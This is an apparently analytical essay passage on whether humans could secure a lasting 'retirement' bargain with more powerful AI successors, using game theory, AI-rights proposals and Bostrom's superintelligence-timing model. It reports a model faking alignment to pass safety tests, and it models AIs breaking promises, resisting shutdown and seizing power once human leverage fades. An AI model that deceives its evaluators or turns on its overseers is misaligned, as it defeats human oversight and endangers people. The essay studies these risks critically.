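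So slow change is safer than sudden change, but it does not preserve humans' share. Successors never have to offer more than humans could get by fighting, and that amount keeps falling. Once successors have a 99 per cent chance of winning, humans can expect only 0.16 out of 20 (less than 1 per cent) from a fight. The model shows how two sides might avoid a war, but it gives retirees no reason to expect an income when they have no chance of winning a war.

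The political scientist James Fearon identified three situations that create a commitment problem. In the first, one side expects to become weaker, as in the example. In the second, each side could gain a large advantage by striking first. In the third, the two sides are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as high ground. According to Powell, Fearon found that the third situation need not cause a war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The declining side gives way a little at a time, because each new demand leaves it no worse off than fighting would. War can break out when a single concession shifts the balance suddenly, as giving up a mountain pass might.

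Computers are also a source of power. Handing over one data centre would make little difference, so people could hand over many, one at a time, without any single handover seeming worth refusing. The last independent chip factory, or the equipment needed to retrain successors, might be more like the mountain pass. People who wanted to keep some leverage would have to identify such assets early and refuse to trade them.

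A record of good behaviour would not prove that successors could be trusted. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in Fearon's and Powell's models the rising side keeps the peace because it gains by waiting. A successor planning to break its promises would therefore have good reason to keep them while it was still gaining power. Real states do not always wait, though. Monteiro and Debs cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war.

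### Finding the year in which a promise fails

Successors with no other reason to keep a promise will keep it only while breaking it would cost them more than keeping it. Suppose supporting every retiree costs successors 0.1 per cent of their income each year. Losing human cooperation would at first cost them 40 per cent of their income, because they depend heavily on people. This loss then shrinks by a fifth each year as machines take over.

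After t years, breaking the promise costs successors 40 × 0.8ᵗ per cent of their income. This is 0.12 per cent in year 26 and 0.097 per cent in year 27, so the promise fails in year 27. Successors would gain nothing by breaking it sooner, because until then human cooperation is worth more to them each year than the retirement costs.

| Yearly cost of the retirement, as a share of successors' income | Promise fails if the cost of breaking it falls by a fifth each year | Promise fails if that cost halves each year |
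|---|---|---|
| 1% | Year 17 | Year 6 |
| 0.1% | Year 27 | Year 9 |
| 0.01% | Year 38 | Year 12 |
| 0.000000045%, Earth's share of the Sun's light | Year 93 | Year 30 |

Making the retirement ten times cheaper extends the bargain by only about ten years if people's leverage falls slowly, or three if it falls quickly. Eventually people have nothing left to offer, and even a very cheap retirement then costs more than their cooperation is worth. But if breaking the promise always cost successors at least 0.2 per cent of their income, for whatever reason, they would never have a selfish reason to break a promise that cost 0.1 per cent to keep. A lasting bargain therefore needs either a penalty that does not fade or successors who want to keep it anyway.

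An uploaded retiree could also take her retirement early by running her mind faster than human speed. If the promise holds for 27 years, she could live a thousand subjective years in that time at about 37 times human speed. But she would need the hardware while computing was still relatively expensive, and someone who wants to keep her biological body could not do this.

### Giving successors the right values

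If successors cared about retirees, they would have a reason not to abandon them that did not depend on human power. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers it promising to work on giving advanced AI good, reflective values, and not merely on making it corrigible (willing to accept human correction). That seems right for retirees in particular, because corrigibility protects them only while somebody is able and willing to correct the AI.

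Developers can't easily tell whether such training has worked. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its Claude model to see whether it would hide its goals during safety tests. The model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed. Developers might find better tests, such as reading a system's goals directly from its internal workings, but watching its behavior while it is still weak will not be enough.

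The values would also have to survive each time successors designed their own successors. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its concern for retirees, that concern would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on an internet forum, argues that sufficiently competent and coordinated AIs could prevent this loss, so even slight concern for humanity might last indefinitely. They would have a motive to do so, since anyone who cares about something wants others to keep looking after it.

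But minds good at preserving their values would also preserve any mistakes in them. MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to one vision of the future, because we know so little about which futures would be best. A general concern for what retirees turn out to want would probably be safer to give successors than a detailed plan for keeping retirees happy. Joan's hosts could have followed such a plan perfectly when they gave her an orchestra that didn't exist.

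### Trade and legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not require AIs to care about people. They assume AIs and humans have different goals and either side could attack the other. Humans could attack by, for example, shutting down or retraining an AI, and AIs could attack by preventing people from pursuing their goals. Under present law, AIs are property, so their owners may delete them at will. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

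| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so people and AIs both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening to punish AIs for attacking would not help much, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose.

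One possible remedy is to give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, while people go on making them work. *AI Rights for Human Safety* models these rights as a transfer of 1,500 in payoff from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs and AIs obey. AIs then get 1,500, which is better than the 1,000 they would get by rebelling, and humans get 3,500. But this works only with the right numbers. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give AIs the more than 1,000 they would need to obey and humans the more than 3,000 they would need to grant the rights.

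Humans could also repeal the rights whenever that suited them, and AIs would know it. Salib and Goldstein say this is because such rights only move benefits from one side to the other. After the transition, uploaded people would be in the position that AIs are in now, and the same criticism applies to much of what they would want from their successors. A right to keep running, or not to be edited, would burden the stronger side and might bring it nothing in return.

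A contract not to attack would not work either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to bring a suit. Salib and Goldstein rely on small trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which AIs could make if they had contract and property rights. Without an enforceable contract, each side would do better by taking what the other had provided and giving nothing back. A court can make cheating less profitable than keeping the contract.

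In their example, each completed trade gives each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack. Peace then becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by attacking if it expects the other to keep trading. Mutual attack is an equilibrium too, so each side must trust the other not to strike first. Legal rights could help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

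The calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end. An AI deciding whether to attack should compare the gain from attacking with what it expects from future trade, not with what it has already earned. If each trade had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, the AI could expect about 3,000 from future trades, less than the 5,000 it would gain by attacking. Peace would be worth more only if the chance were below about one in 1,667.

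Trade could end because people have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal would then stop protecting humans, but they think this might take longer to happen than most people expect. People may stay better than AIs at some jobs, particularly those that need manual dexterity. Even if AIs become better at everything, they may still hire people because of comparative advantage, since the AIs' own time would be too valuable to spend on simple work.

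For example, suppose that an AI can earn $1,000 an hour, and that it takes a minute to do a job that takes a person an hour. Doing the job would cost the AI about $17 in lost earnings, so it could gain by paying a person $15 to do it. But if the AI sped up until the job took it one second, it would pay no more than 28 cents for the person's hour of work. They could still trade, but the person couldn't live on that wage.

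Salib and Goldstein have some evidence that trade promotes peace. They cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the early part of the proposal more credible. But both sides had something to offer each other, so the results are little evidence of what happens when one side no longer does.

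Relying on trade to protect a retirement is also odd, because someone who must stay useful to be safe has not really retired. Retirees could lease out land or energy supplies instead of working, but a tenant strong enough to take these assets would need another reason to keep paying rent.

The proposal might also harm uploads by grouping them with other AIs. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs general rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because an AI could use these rights to become dangerous. But uploaded people need mental privacy. Any such law should therefore distinguish an upload of modest abilities from an AI that could copy itself a million times, and perhaps from an upload that wanted to do the same.

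### Rivals and assets that are hard to seize

Hanson's argument about shared law suggests that punishment by other successors is another penalty that might not fade. Even a small chance of punishment could be enough to deter cheating. If supporting retirees cost a successor 0.1 per cent of its income, and punishment would cost it 5 per cent, a 2 per cent chance of punishment each year would cancel the benefit of cheating.

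But the other successors would need a reason to punish a powerful cheat, since doing so would take a lot of resources and the retirees could give them nothing in return. Even a dozen successors might prefer to share what the cheat took if they were indifferent to the retirees. A single successor that cared about the retirees might be enough to protect them if it was strong. Many copies of one AI may not count as rivals at all. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies with identical goals will in effect act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate.

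People could also make their property hard to take by spreading it among many countries or locking valuable equipment with cryptographic keys. *AI Rights for Human Safety* mentions a "dead hand", a system that, if AIs took over, would automatically destroy resources they wanted. The name comes from a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even after an enemy had killed the country's leaders.

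A system that destroyed only the retirees' own property when someone seized it would be a weak deterrent. Suppose retirees own 1 per cent of the world's computers and the system destroys nine-tenths of those during a seizure. Successors would still gain 0.1 per cent of the world's total, and the retirees would lose everything, including any hardware they were running on. To make seizure unprofitable, the system would have to threaten something successors already owned. Successors would then have good reason to find and disable it, and an accident could kill the people it was meant to protect.

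### Hopes of reward and appeals for mercy

Some people hope that grateful successors will reward them for helping the transition go well. This would require no agreement now, because very capable minds could presumably work out who had helped. The rewards could be enormous by present standards. If successors set aside 1 per cent of all resources for those who had prevented disaster, and divided it in proportion to how much each had reduced the risk, someone who had lowered it by one in a million would receive a hundred-millionth of the total.

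Rewarding people for their help also raises the commitment problem, because successors will already have received the help when the reward is due. History is not very encouraging. Societies often honor their benefactors with statues but rarely provide their families with an income, and Thomas Jefferson died in debt. Holocaust survivors and Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War did receive payments, but as compensation for injustice and after long political struggles. Successors could certainly afford to be more generous.

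Some decision theorists think successors would have a reason to reward people who helped them. On their view, a rational agent should follow the policy with the best results given that others may predict it, even when it is too late to influence them. If successors follow a policy of rewarding past helpers, people have a reason to help them. But this gives people an incentive only if they can predict what successors will do, and at present they can't do that very well. Rewards for helpers would also leave out most of humanity.

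Other writers appeal to successors directly. Chakrabarti (2025) has addressed an open letter to future AIs, revising a 2023 letter by James Miller and others. He hopes that it will find its way into the data on which companies train AIs. He assumes that successors might neither love nor hate us, and offers them several selfish reasons for keeping us alive:

- They might later discover a reason to want humans, and bringing us back could cost more than keeping us.
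- They might be in a simulation that somebody is using to test whether they can be trusted.
- They might meet aliens, or a hidden rival that cares about humans, who would judge them by how they had treated us.
- The speed of light would limit their control over distant agents they had created. Sparing us might help to establish a norm against killing one's creators, which would later protect them.
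- They might want others to respect their own property, and could encourage this by respecting ours.

These reasons can matter even if they are improbable, as long as sparing people takes few resources. If it took a billionth of the successors' resources, they would have a selfish reason to do it whenever it removed more than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. But other improbable scenarios support the opposite conclusion. The aliens might disapprove of humans, or the designers of the simulation might be testing whether an AI wastes resources. Chakrabarti accepts that a very capable AI would probably already know his arguments and be able to refute them.

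Several of the arguments also support the survival of humanity better than the survival of the people now alive. A successor that wanted to keep its options open could store some human DNA and a copy of the internet. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one commenter suggests that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could later use such records to restart humanity, with AIs acting as the first human society. This would kill everyone now living, as the commenter admits, so on a person-affecting view it would hardly count as keeping the bargain.

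### Whether a very cheap retirement needs a bargain

Even slightly kind successors might support retirees if doing so took almost none of their resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will probably survive and live fairly well on a very small share of resources, but will permanently lose any chance of a larger one. It compares our position to that of a civilisation of intelligent octopuses discovered by humans. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if keeping them alive was completely safe and took almost no resources, and AIs trained on human writing might feel the same about us.

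The post also explains why we should not expect successors to treat us as we treat farm animals. Those animals suffer as a side effect of producing food that people want. Technologically mature successors would have no use for humans, so they would not need to harm us to extract anything. They could also give humanity a great deal in absolute terms while giving up only a tiny share of their resources. The post estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable, so a whole galaxy for humans would be one four-billionth of the total.

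Yudkowsky rejected this kind of reasoning in a 2024 essay about sunlight. If successors one day surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he does not send $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky argued that successors would likewise need a reason to leave the gap, however little sunlight they would lose.

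He is right that being rich enough to spare us easily would not give successors a motive to do it, and his argument seems decisive against anyone who thinks wealth alone would be enough. It is weaker against someone who expects successors to be slightly kind, because kindness would be a motive. The comparison with Arnault is also a little unfair. Giving $77.18 to each of eight billion people would cost Arnault over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune. There is only one humanity, so successors could help all of us without having to help billions of similar claimants. Rich people also pay to preserve some things just because they think them worth preserving. For example, a commenter under the post mentions that Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11's rocket engines recovered from the ocean floor.

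But the commenter also points out that if successors preserved us as interesting objects, we would not get to choose how. The engines, for example, went to a museum. Successors might keep a few human specimens, or store everybody's brain scan and never run it, so a retiree also needs them to care what she wants.

In 2023, the AI researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano argued about whether AIs would care even slightly about what humans want. Christiano thought people care slightly about whether weaker creatures get what those creatures want. He expected humanity as a whole to spend well over a millionth of its resources on this, and thought AIs might be similar. Even so, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. Soares replied that human kindness depends on particular features of our evolution, which training an AI might not reproduce.

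Soares had also argued in 2022 that trade would not save us. A rational AI might cooperate with people whose cooperation depended on its own. But people can't see into an AI's mind well enough to know whether it will keep a bargain, so their cooperation would not reliably depend on whether it does. This argument doesn't rule out small contracts that a court can enforce while people are still useful, but it is a serious objection to one large promise of care after the transition.

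Successors may also have to give up much more to leave the Earth to people during the transition than afterwards. The Earth is a tiny part of the reachable universe, but at first it would be nearly everything successors had. They might want to cover it with factories at once, and every year they left it alone would delay whatever they planned to build elsewhere. An impatient successor could refuse to accept that delay even if it cared slightly about people.

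Successors could avoid the delay by scanning everyone, clearing the planet, and running the uploads later. The discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions this as possibly the option that uses the fewest resources. Successors who are only slightly kind might therefore make uploading compulsory. Someone who accepts the psychological view of survival might be content with that if her new life was good, but on the bodily view, the successors would have killed her to avoid a delay.

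### Who could sign

Salib and Goldstein model all humans as one player, but some people have more leverage than others. A few companies own most of the computers that run advanced AIs, and a few governments could order those companies to stop running them. Any of these companies or governments could bargain with an AI. Workers who had already lost their jobs and countries without an AI industry would have little to offer. Children and people whose brains were in storage could not sign an agreement, and an upload might not even count as a legal person in Tennessee.

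People who do sign a deal with an AI may also put everyone else at risk. Salib and Goldstein note that a company gains from shutting down or replacing an AI that has unwanted goals, while others bear much of the risk if the AI fights back. A company that made a deal with its AI instead could do similar harm by offering it more computing power in exchange for a comfortable future for the company's directors. The AI might then use that computing power to become too strong for anyone else to bargain with.

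A private deal can be tempting even if the person signing it knows this. Imagine 100 people who each own 1 per cent of the world's computers, and suppose that the value of each person's retirement depends on what the others do:

- If all of them hold out for a deal that covers everyone, each gets a retirement worth 10.
- If one sells early while the rest hold out, the seller gets 12.
- If all of them sell separately, each gets 3, because none of them has any leverage left.
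- Someone who holds out after the others have sold gets nothing.

Each owner does better by selling, whatever the others do, so they all sell and end up with 3 instead of 10. Even the first seller may not keep her 12. She gave up her leverage over the successors when she sold, and once they have the other owners' computers as well, nobody can make them provide the retirement they promised her.

Small private deals may still be useful. If an AI repeatedly carries out ordinary contracts with many people, both sides learn how enforcement works, and courts get practice before the stakes become large. Private deals are dangerous when they trade away something everyone needs, such as the ability to halt training, for benefits that only a few people will receive.

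Governments could reduce this danger by banning private sales of such powers, and by requiring that any retirement terms successors offer one person be open to everyone alive. A treaty would have to cover all the countries with large AI industries, because successors could otherwise deal with any that stayed out. Countries with little leverage would need the stronger ones to include their citizens. They could reasonably ask for shares, land or prepaid computing at the start, since a promise of payments after year 27 might be worth very little.

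## The choice for people alive now between hurrying, waiting and brain preservation

Negotiating such a treaty would take years, and about 170,000 people die every day. On a person-affecting view, a retirement that begins after your death is worth nothing to you, and its benefits to people born later do not make up for your loss. Anyone who holds this view therefore has a strong reason to hurry, although hurrying might kill everybody, including the people alive now.

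In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much of this danger is worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. He thinks developing superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human) is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

### Now or never

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it:

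1. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average.
2. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average.
3. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, life expectancy after choosing it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

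The threshold is as high as 97 per cent because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because it assumes people still die in accidents and leaves out uploads with backup copies. In online discussion of the paper, he said that the 97 per cent figure is only the risk below which life expectancy would rise, not the level of risk that is acceptable.

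### Waiting for the danger to fall

A third option is to delay the launch, as a patient might postpone surgery until the surgeon improves. Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. His formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table gives the results for several starting risks.

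| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow and very fast progress can both favour an early launch, because waiting adds little safety if research achieves little, and people don't need to wait long if it achieves a great deal. The launch can still be dangerous after a short wait. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls each year by 5 per cent of its current level, people should launch after nine years, when there is still nearly one chance in three that everyone dies.

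Bostrom next adds a discount rate, which makes a year of life count for less the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, the centuries after a launch lose most of their value. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent, people should then wait 15 years instead of nine, until the risk falls to 23 per cent. The same rate lowers the original threshold, for the choice between now and never, from 97 to 44 per cent.

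Life after a launch might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the 15-year wait would shrink to six years. If it were a thousand times as good, the wait would disappear, unless the risk was above about 52 per cent and still falling at the same rate. In that case people should still wait, because when the new life is that good, almost all that matters is the chance of reaching it, and waiting can improve that chance. If the new life is good enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants it sooner.

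Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. In the simple comparison, this lowers the threshold only to 93 per cent.

These figures are averages over people with very different amounts of time left. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, someone with a life expectancy of five years should want a launch as soon as the risk is below 79 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 23 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours hurrying, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

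Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view that the old have already had their share of life. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little, so the young would get more weight and the optimal wait would be much longer. He argues that old age is unattractive mainly for reasons that good medicine would remove, such as pain and illness. Hospital patients over 80 have been reluctant to give up time alive for better health, which supports him.

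### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers build a superintelligence. Before then, they have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it in confinement and use its abilities to help make it safer. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as they run out of easy problems.

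Suppose that one year of work on the finished system cuts the risk of launching it from 20 to 10 per cent, and a second year cuts it only to 9 per cent. About 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. Someone alive at the start then has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the long life if the system is launched immediately, 88 per cent after a one-year wait, and 87 per cent after two years. Waiting one year therefore gives that person the best chance, and waiting a second year slightly lowers it.

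This is why Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly towards the capability, then pause before deploying it widely, often for a few months to a few years. In some versions of the model, they should even speed up the early work, because the best opportunities for safety research come only at the end.

The length of the pause should also depend on what testing shows. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80 per cent risk of causing catastrophe has an 80 per cent chance of failing each test, so a few tests will usually reveal the danger. A few tests are much less useful for distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Testing helps only if those in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

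A serious weakness in Bostrom's recommendation to go fast and then pause is that people may well do only the first part, which is easier. Developers who have just raced to build something enormously valuable will be under great pressure to use it, and rivals may be close behind. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause would be one in which the leading company uses up its lead on precautions, but he says current leads are only a few months long.

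### What the model leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves it to other work to consider the interests of people who do not yet exist, as well as what he calls arcane considerations, such as simulations, aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He also models the launch date as something that somebody can choose. In reality, an attempt to pause could drive research into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress was more explosive when it resumed. A temporary ban might also become permanent, especially if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

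The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. Suppose a launch has a chance y of leading to 1,400 years as bad as the good years would be good. Launching is then better than never launching only if x + 2y is below 97 per cent, so each percentage point of y counts as much as two percentage points of extinction risk. It might count for much more for an uploaded person.

### Objections from people who would be put at risk

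*Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, calls Bostrom's paper reckless. Häggström complains that its striking comparisons encourage haste, while its disclaimers let Bostrom say he was only working out what one moral view implies. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the analysis that counts future generations until later, when it may be too late.

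Bostrom replied to similar criticism online that he does not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. His earlier papers had focused on future generations, and he pointed out that governments take even less account of those generations than of their present citizens. This is a fair defence of the research, but a less convincing one of the surgery comparison, which readers will remember longer than the disclaimers.

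Häggström also objects that the calculation ignores most of what people want. Someone might want her children to outlive her and humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because love for grandchildren is a reason to wait and love for parents is a reason to hurry. That deals with concern for particular people, but not with the wish for humanity to continue. Nobody would survive a launch that goes wrong, whereas a grandmother who dies today is survived by her family and her town.

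The person-affecting view can account for that wish. On a desire theory of welfare, extinction is bad for a living woman if she wants humanity to continue, even if she would have died that year anyway. Bostrom leaves this out because he measures her interests in years of good life. Even a modest concern for the future would change his results a good deal. In the example where the risk started at 50 per cent, suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. They could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16 per cent instead of 32.

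Another objection is that the calculation would justify gambling with other people's lives. A footnote in the paper allows the risk of catastrophe to be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone is no worse than deliberately killing 30 per cent of people to give the rest very long lives. Most of us would call the second plan mass murder. But anyone who cares about humanity's future should think the first plan is even worse, because it could leave no survivors.

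Bostrom answered that allowing technological progress to continue may be morally different from killing people, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would object to. Both points have some merit, but a company that launches a system it believes has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue.

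Surgeons also need their patients' consent, and Häggström is shocked that the paper says nothing about it. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority vote would not fully answer the objection about gambling, since a dying majority could still outvote the young, but it would be far better than leaving the decision to a few executives.

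### Whether the far future can matter most to you

Parfit held that distant years count for less as psychological connections weaken, and this applies to the promised 1,400 years too. Gustafsson and Kosonen model this discount in *Prudential Longtermism*. If each year preserves a fraction w of your connection to the person you were the year before, a year of life n years from now counts for wⁿ as much as a year now.

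This works like a discount rate, but it reflects the loss of connection rather than impatience. Bostrom's threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97 per cent to 69 per cent if w is 99 per cent, and to 32 per cent if w is 95 per cent. Someone who holds the bodily view can ignore this adjustment as long as her brain survives.

Gustafsson and Kosonen mainly ask whether the far future could dominate the self-interest of a person alive now, an idea they call prudential longtermism. In its weak form, a person can expect more years of life after the next century than during it. In its strong form, she can expect at least 10,000 times as many, which requires a life expectancy of over a million years.

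The weak form doesn't require much optimism. If medicine stopped ageing and the yearly risk of death stayed at 0.13 per cent, the rate for Americans aged about 30, life expectancy would be about 770 years. If a 30-year-old who otherwise had 50 years left had even an 8 per cent chance of benefiting from such medicine, most of her expected years of life would be more than a century away. The strong form would require a yearly risk of death below one in a million, which stopping ageing wouldn't achieve by itself because people would still die in accidents.

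A single upload that ran forever might not be enough either. With w at 99 per cent, even an infinite life would be worth only 99 years at full value. For the years after the first century to be worth 10,000 times as much as the first century itself, the upload would have to keep 99.9999 per cent of its psychology each year, but it would probably prefer to forget some things to make room for others.

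Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore rely on branching. They compare three futures for a woman who is about to be uploaded, with all the years equally good:

- In the first, one upload lives for four years.
- In the second, that upload still lives for four years, and another lives for one.
- In the third, two uploads live for three years each.

The second future seems at least as good for her as the first, since it only adds a happy year. The third seems better than the second, because one upload loses a year while the other gains two. So the third is better than the first, and she should prefer more copies even if each has a shorter life. If the copies kept making copies, their number could grow faster than her connection to them weakened, and most of what mattered to her would lie in the far future.

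The argument depends on whether she should count a second upload's years as an addition to her own life. Someone who sees the second upload as more like a sister will not think its two extra years make up for the year the first one loses. Gustafsson and Kosonen also accept that, on their view, an enormous number of uploads with lives barely worth living would be better for her than a few with wonderful lives. This implies that she should give up a good retirement for enough poor ones, which is a strong reason to doubt that the value of each branch can simply be added together.

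If they are right, even a small chance of successful uploading could outweigh everything else in a selfish person's plans. They conclude that such a person should support life extension research, try not to die early, and accept more risk from AI than other longtermists would. But accepting that risk makes sense only if faster AI is the best way to reach the future in time.

### Preserving the brain as a way to wait

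A person who expects to die too soon could have her brain preserved instead. Cryonics, the older method, replaces the blood with antifreeze chemicals and cools the body to −196°C in liquid nitrogen, so that the water in the tissue hardens like glass without forming ice crystals that would damage the cells. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* reports that the Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000 for this and stores more than 250 people.

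In the newer method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians fix the brain chemically before adding the antifreeze and cooling it. This preserves fine detail very well, and Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* reports that it won a prize in 2018 for preserving the brain structure of a large mammal. But it does not preserve the brain's ability to work. Fixation therefore makes sense mainly for someone who hopes to be uploaded, while cryonics leaves open the hope of reviving the original brain.

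The choice between fixation and cryonics depends on one's view of survival. On the bodily view, fixation is death, but cryonics might save a person even if she woke with no memories. On the psychological view, she should choose whichever method better preserves her memory and character.

Memory seems to survive a complete halt in the brain's electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the field, describes surgical patients whom doctors cool until that activity stops, and avalanche survivors whose hearts had stopped in the cold. Both groups can recover with their long-term memories and personalities intact, though very recent memories may be more fragile. Worms have also kept a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived. But *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a paper co-written by one of the worm researchers, cautions that nobody has independently repeated the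 experiment and that a worm has only about 300 neurons.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including a group of memory specialists, for *What are memories made of?* About 70 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly, but respondents did not agree on which physical details matter. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that someone could extract memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and the same chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield a successful emulation. The median forecasts for the first emulations were around 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

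Forty per cent is surprisingly high for an idea that many people regard as science fiction. But it is an opinion about what is possible in principle, and one of the survey's authors works for a foundation that promotes preservation. Formosa Deportiva describes another survey, in which over 300 American physicians were less hopeful. Their median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for revival.

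IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* reports that Nectome, an American company, planned in 2018 to start pumping in the chemicals while the client was still alive, a procedure its founders called "100 percent fatal". The main news of 2026 was that the company had preserved the fine structure of a pig's brain by starting about ten minutes after death, as Al Bayan's *تجربة ناجحة لحفظ الدماغ من التلف بعد الوفاة* reported in June. The company then cooled the brain to −32°C, which is far easier to maintain than the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

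Starting preservation after death removes a large legal and moral obstacle. But ten minutes is very little time, so the method suits someone who dies in a planned way with a team at the bedside, not someone who has a stroke alone at home. The result also shows only that the structure survived, and nobody has yet read a memory from a preserved brain.

### How preservation changes the comparison

If preservation works, people who die before the launch can still be revived after it. The next table adds preservation to the example in which the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. It assumes that everybody who dies is preserved, that only a successful launch leads to revival, and that a catastrophe destroys the preserved along with the living.

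| Chance that a preserved person gets the long life after a successful launch | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 years | 32% |
| 10% | 11 years | 29% |
| 20% | 13 years | 26% |
| 50% | 25 years | 14% |
| 80% | 62 years | 2% |

Brain preservation would be a strong reason to slow down only if it were reliable. Suppose the woman who gave an upload an 80 per cent chance of being conscious and a 50 per cent chance of being her also accepts the neuroscientists' 40 per cent estimate for preservation. Her chance of surviving as a conscious upload is then 16 per cent. It falls to about 6 per cent if she has to wait until 2125 and her brain has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in storage each year.

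Even so, 6 per cent of 1,400 years is 83 years, about twice the years she has left. If a 97 per cent risk of death is worth taking for such a long life, a 94 per cent chance that preservation fails should hardly deter her, because she loses only money and endangers nobody else. The same doubts apply, though. If she discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, a life that starts in 2125 is worth about a twentieth as much to her.

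Bostrom agreed online that progress in cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer, and thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already work. But hardly anyone signs up, and he expected formidable social obstacles. Preservation also separates people from their friends and their place in society. He had more hope for medicine that slows ageing, which people would accept more readily, though progress has been slow. Until either becomes common, preservation can change an individual's reasons for hurrying much more than it changes the reasons for the world as a whole to hurry.

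Like a stored upload, a preserved brain could end up with someone who would misuse it. Nectome is willing to follow a client's instructions to cremate her preserved body if events make revival look too dangerous. The client would have to describe those events in advance, and someone would have to notice them in time.

### Taking money with you

A preserved person will need money for storage, revival and hardware, but the law treats her as dead, and the dead can't own property. Some people who sign up for cryonics therefore set up a revival trust. They give money to a trustee, who invests it and may pay for storage. Relatives or a charity may benefit in the meantime, but the trustee must support the founder if she is ever revived.

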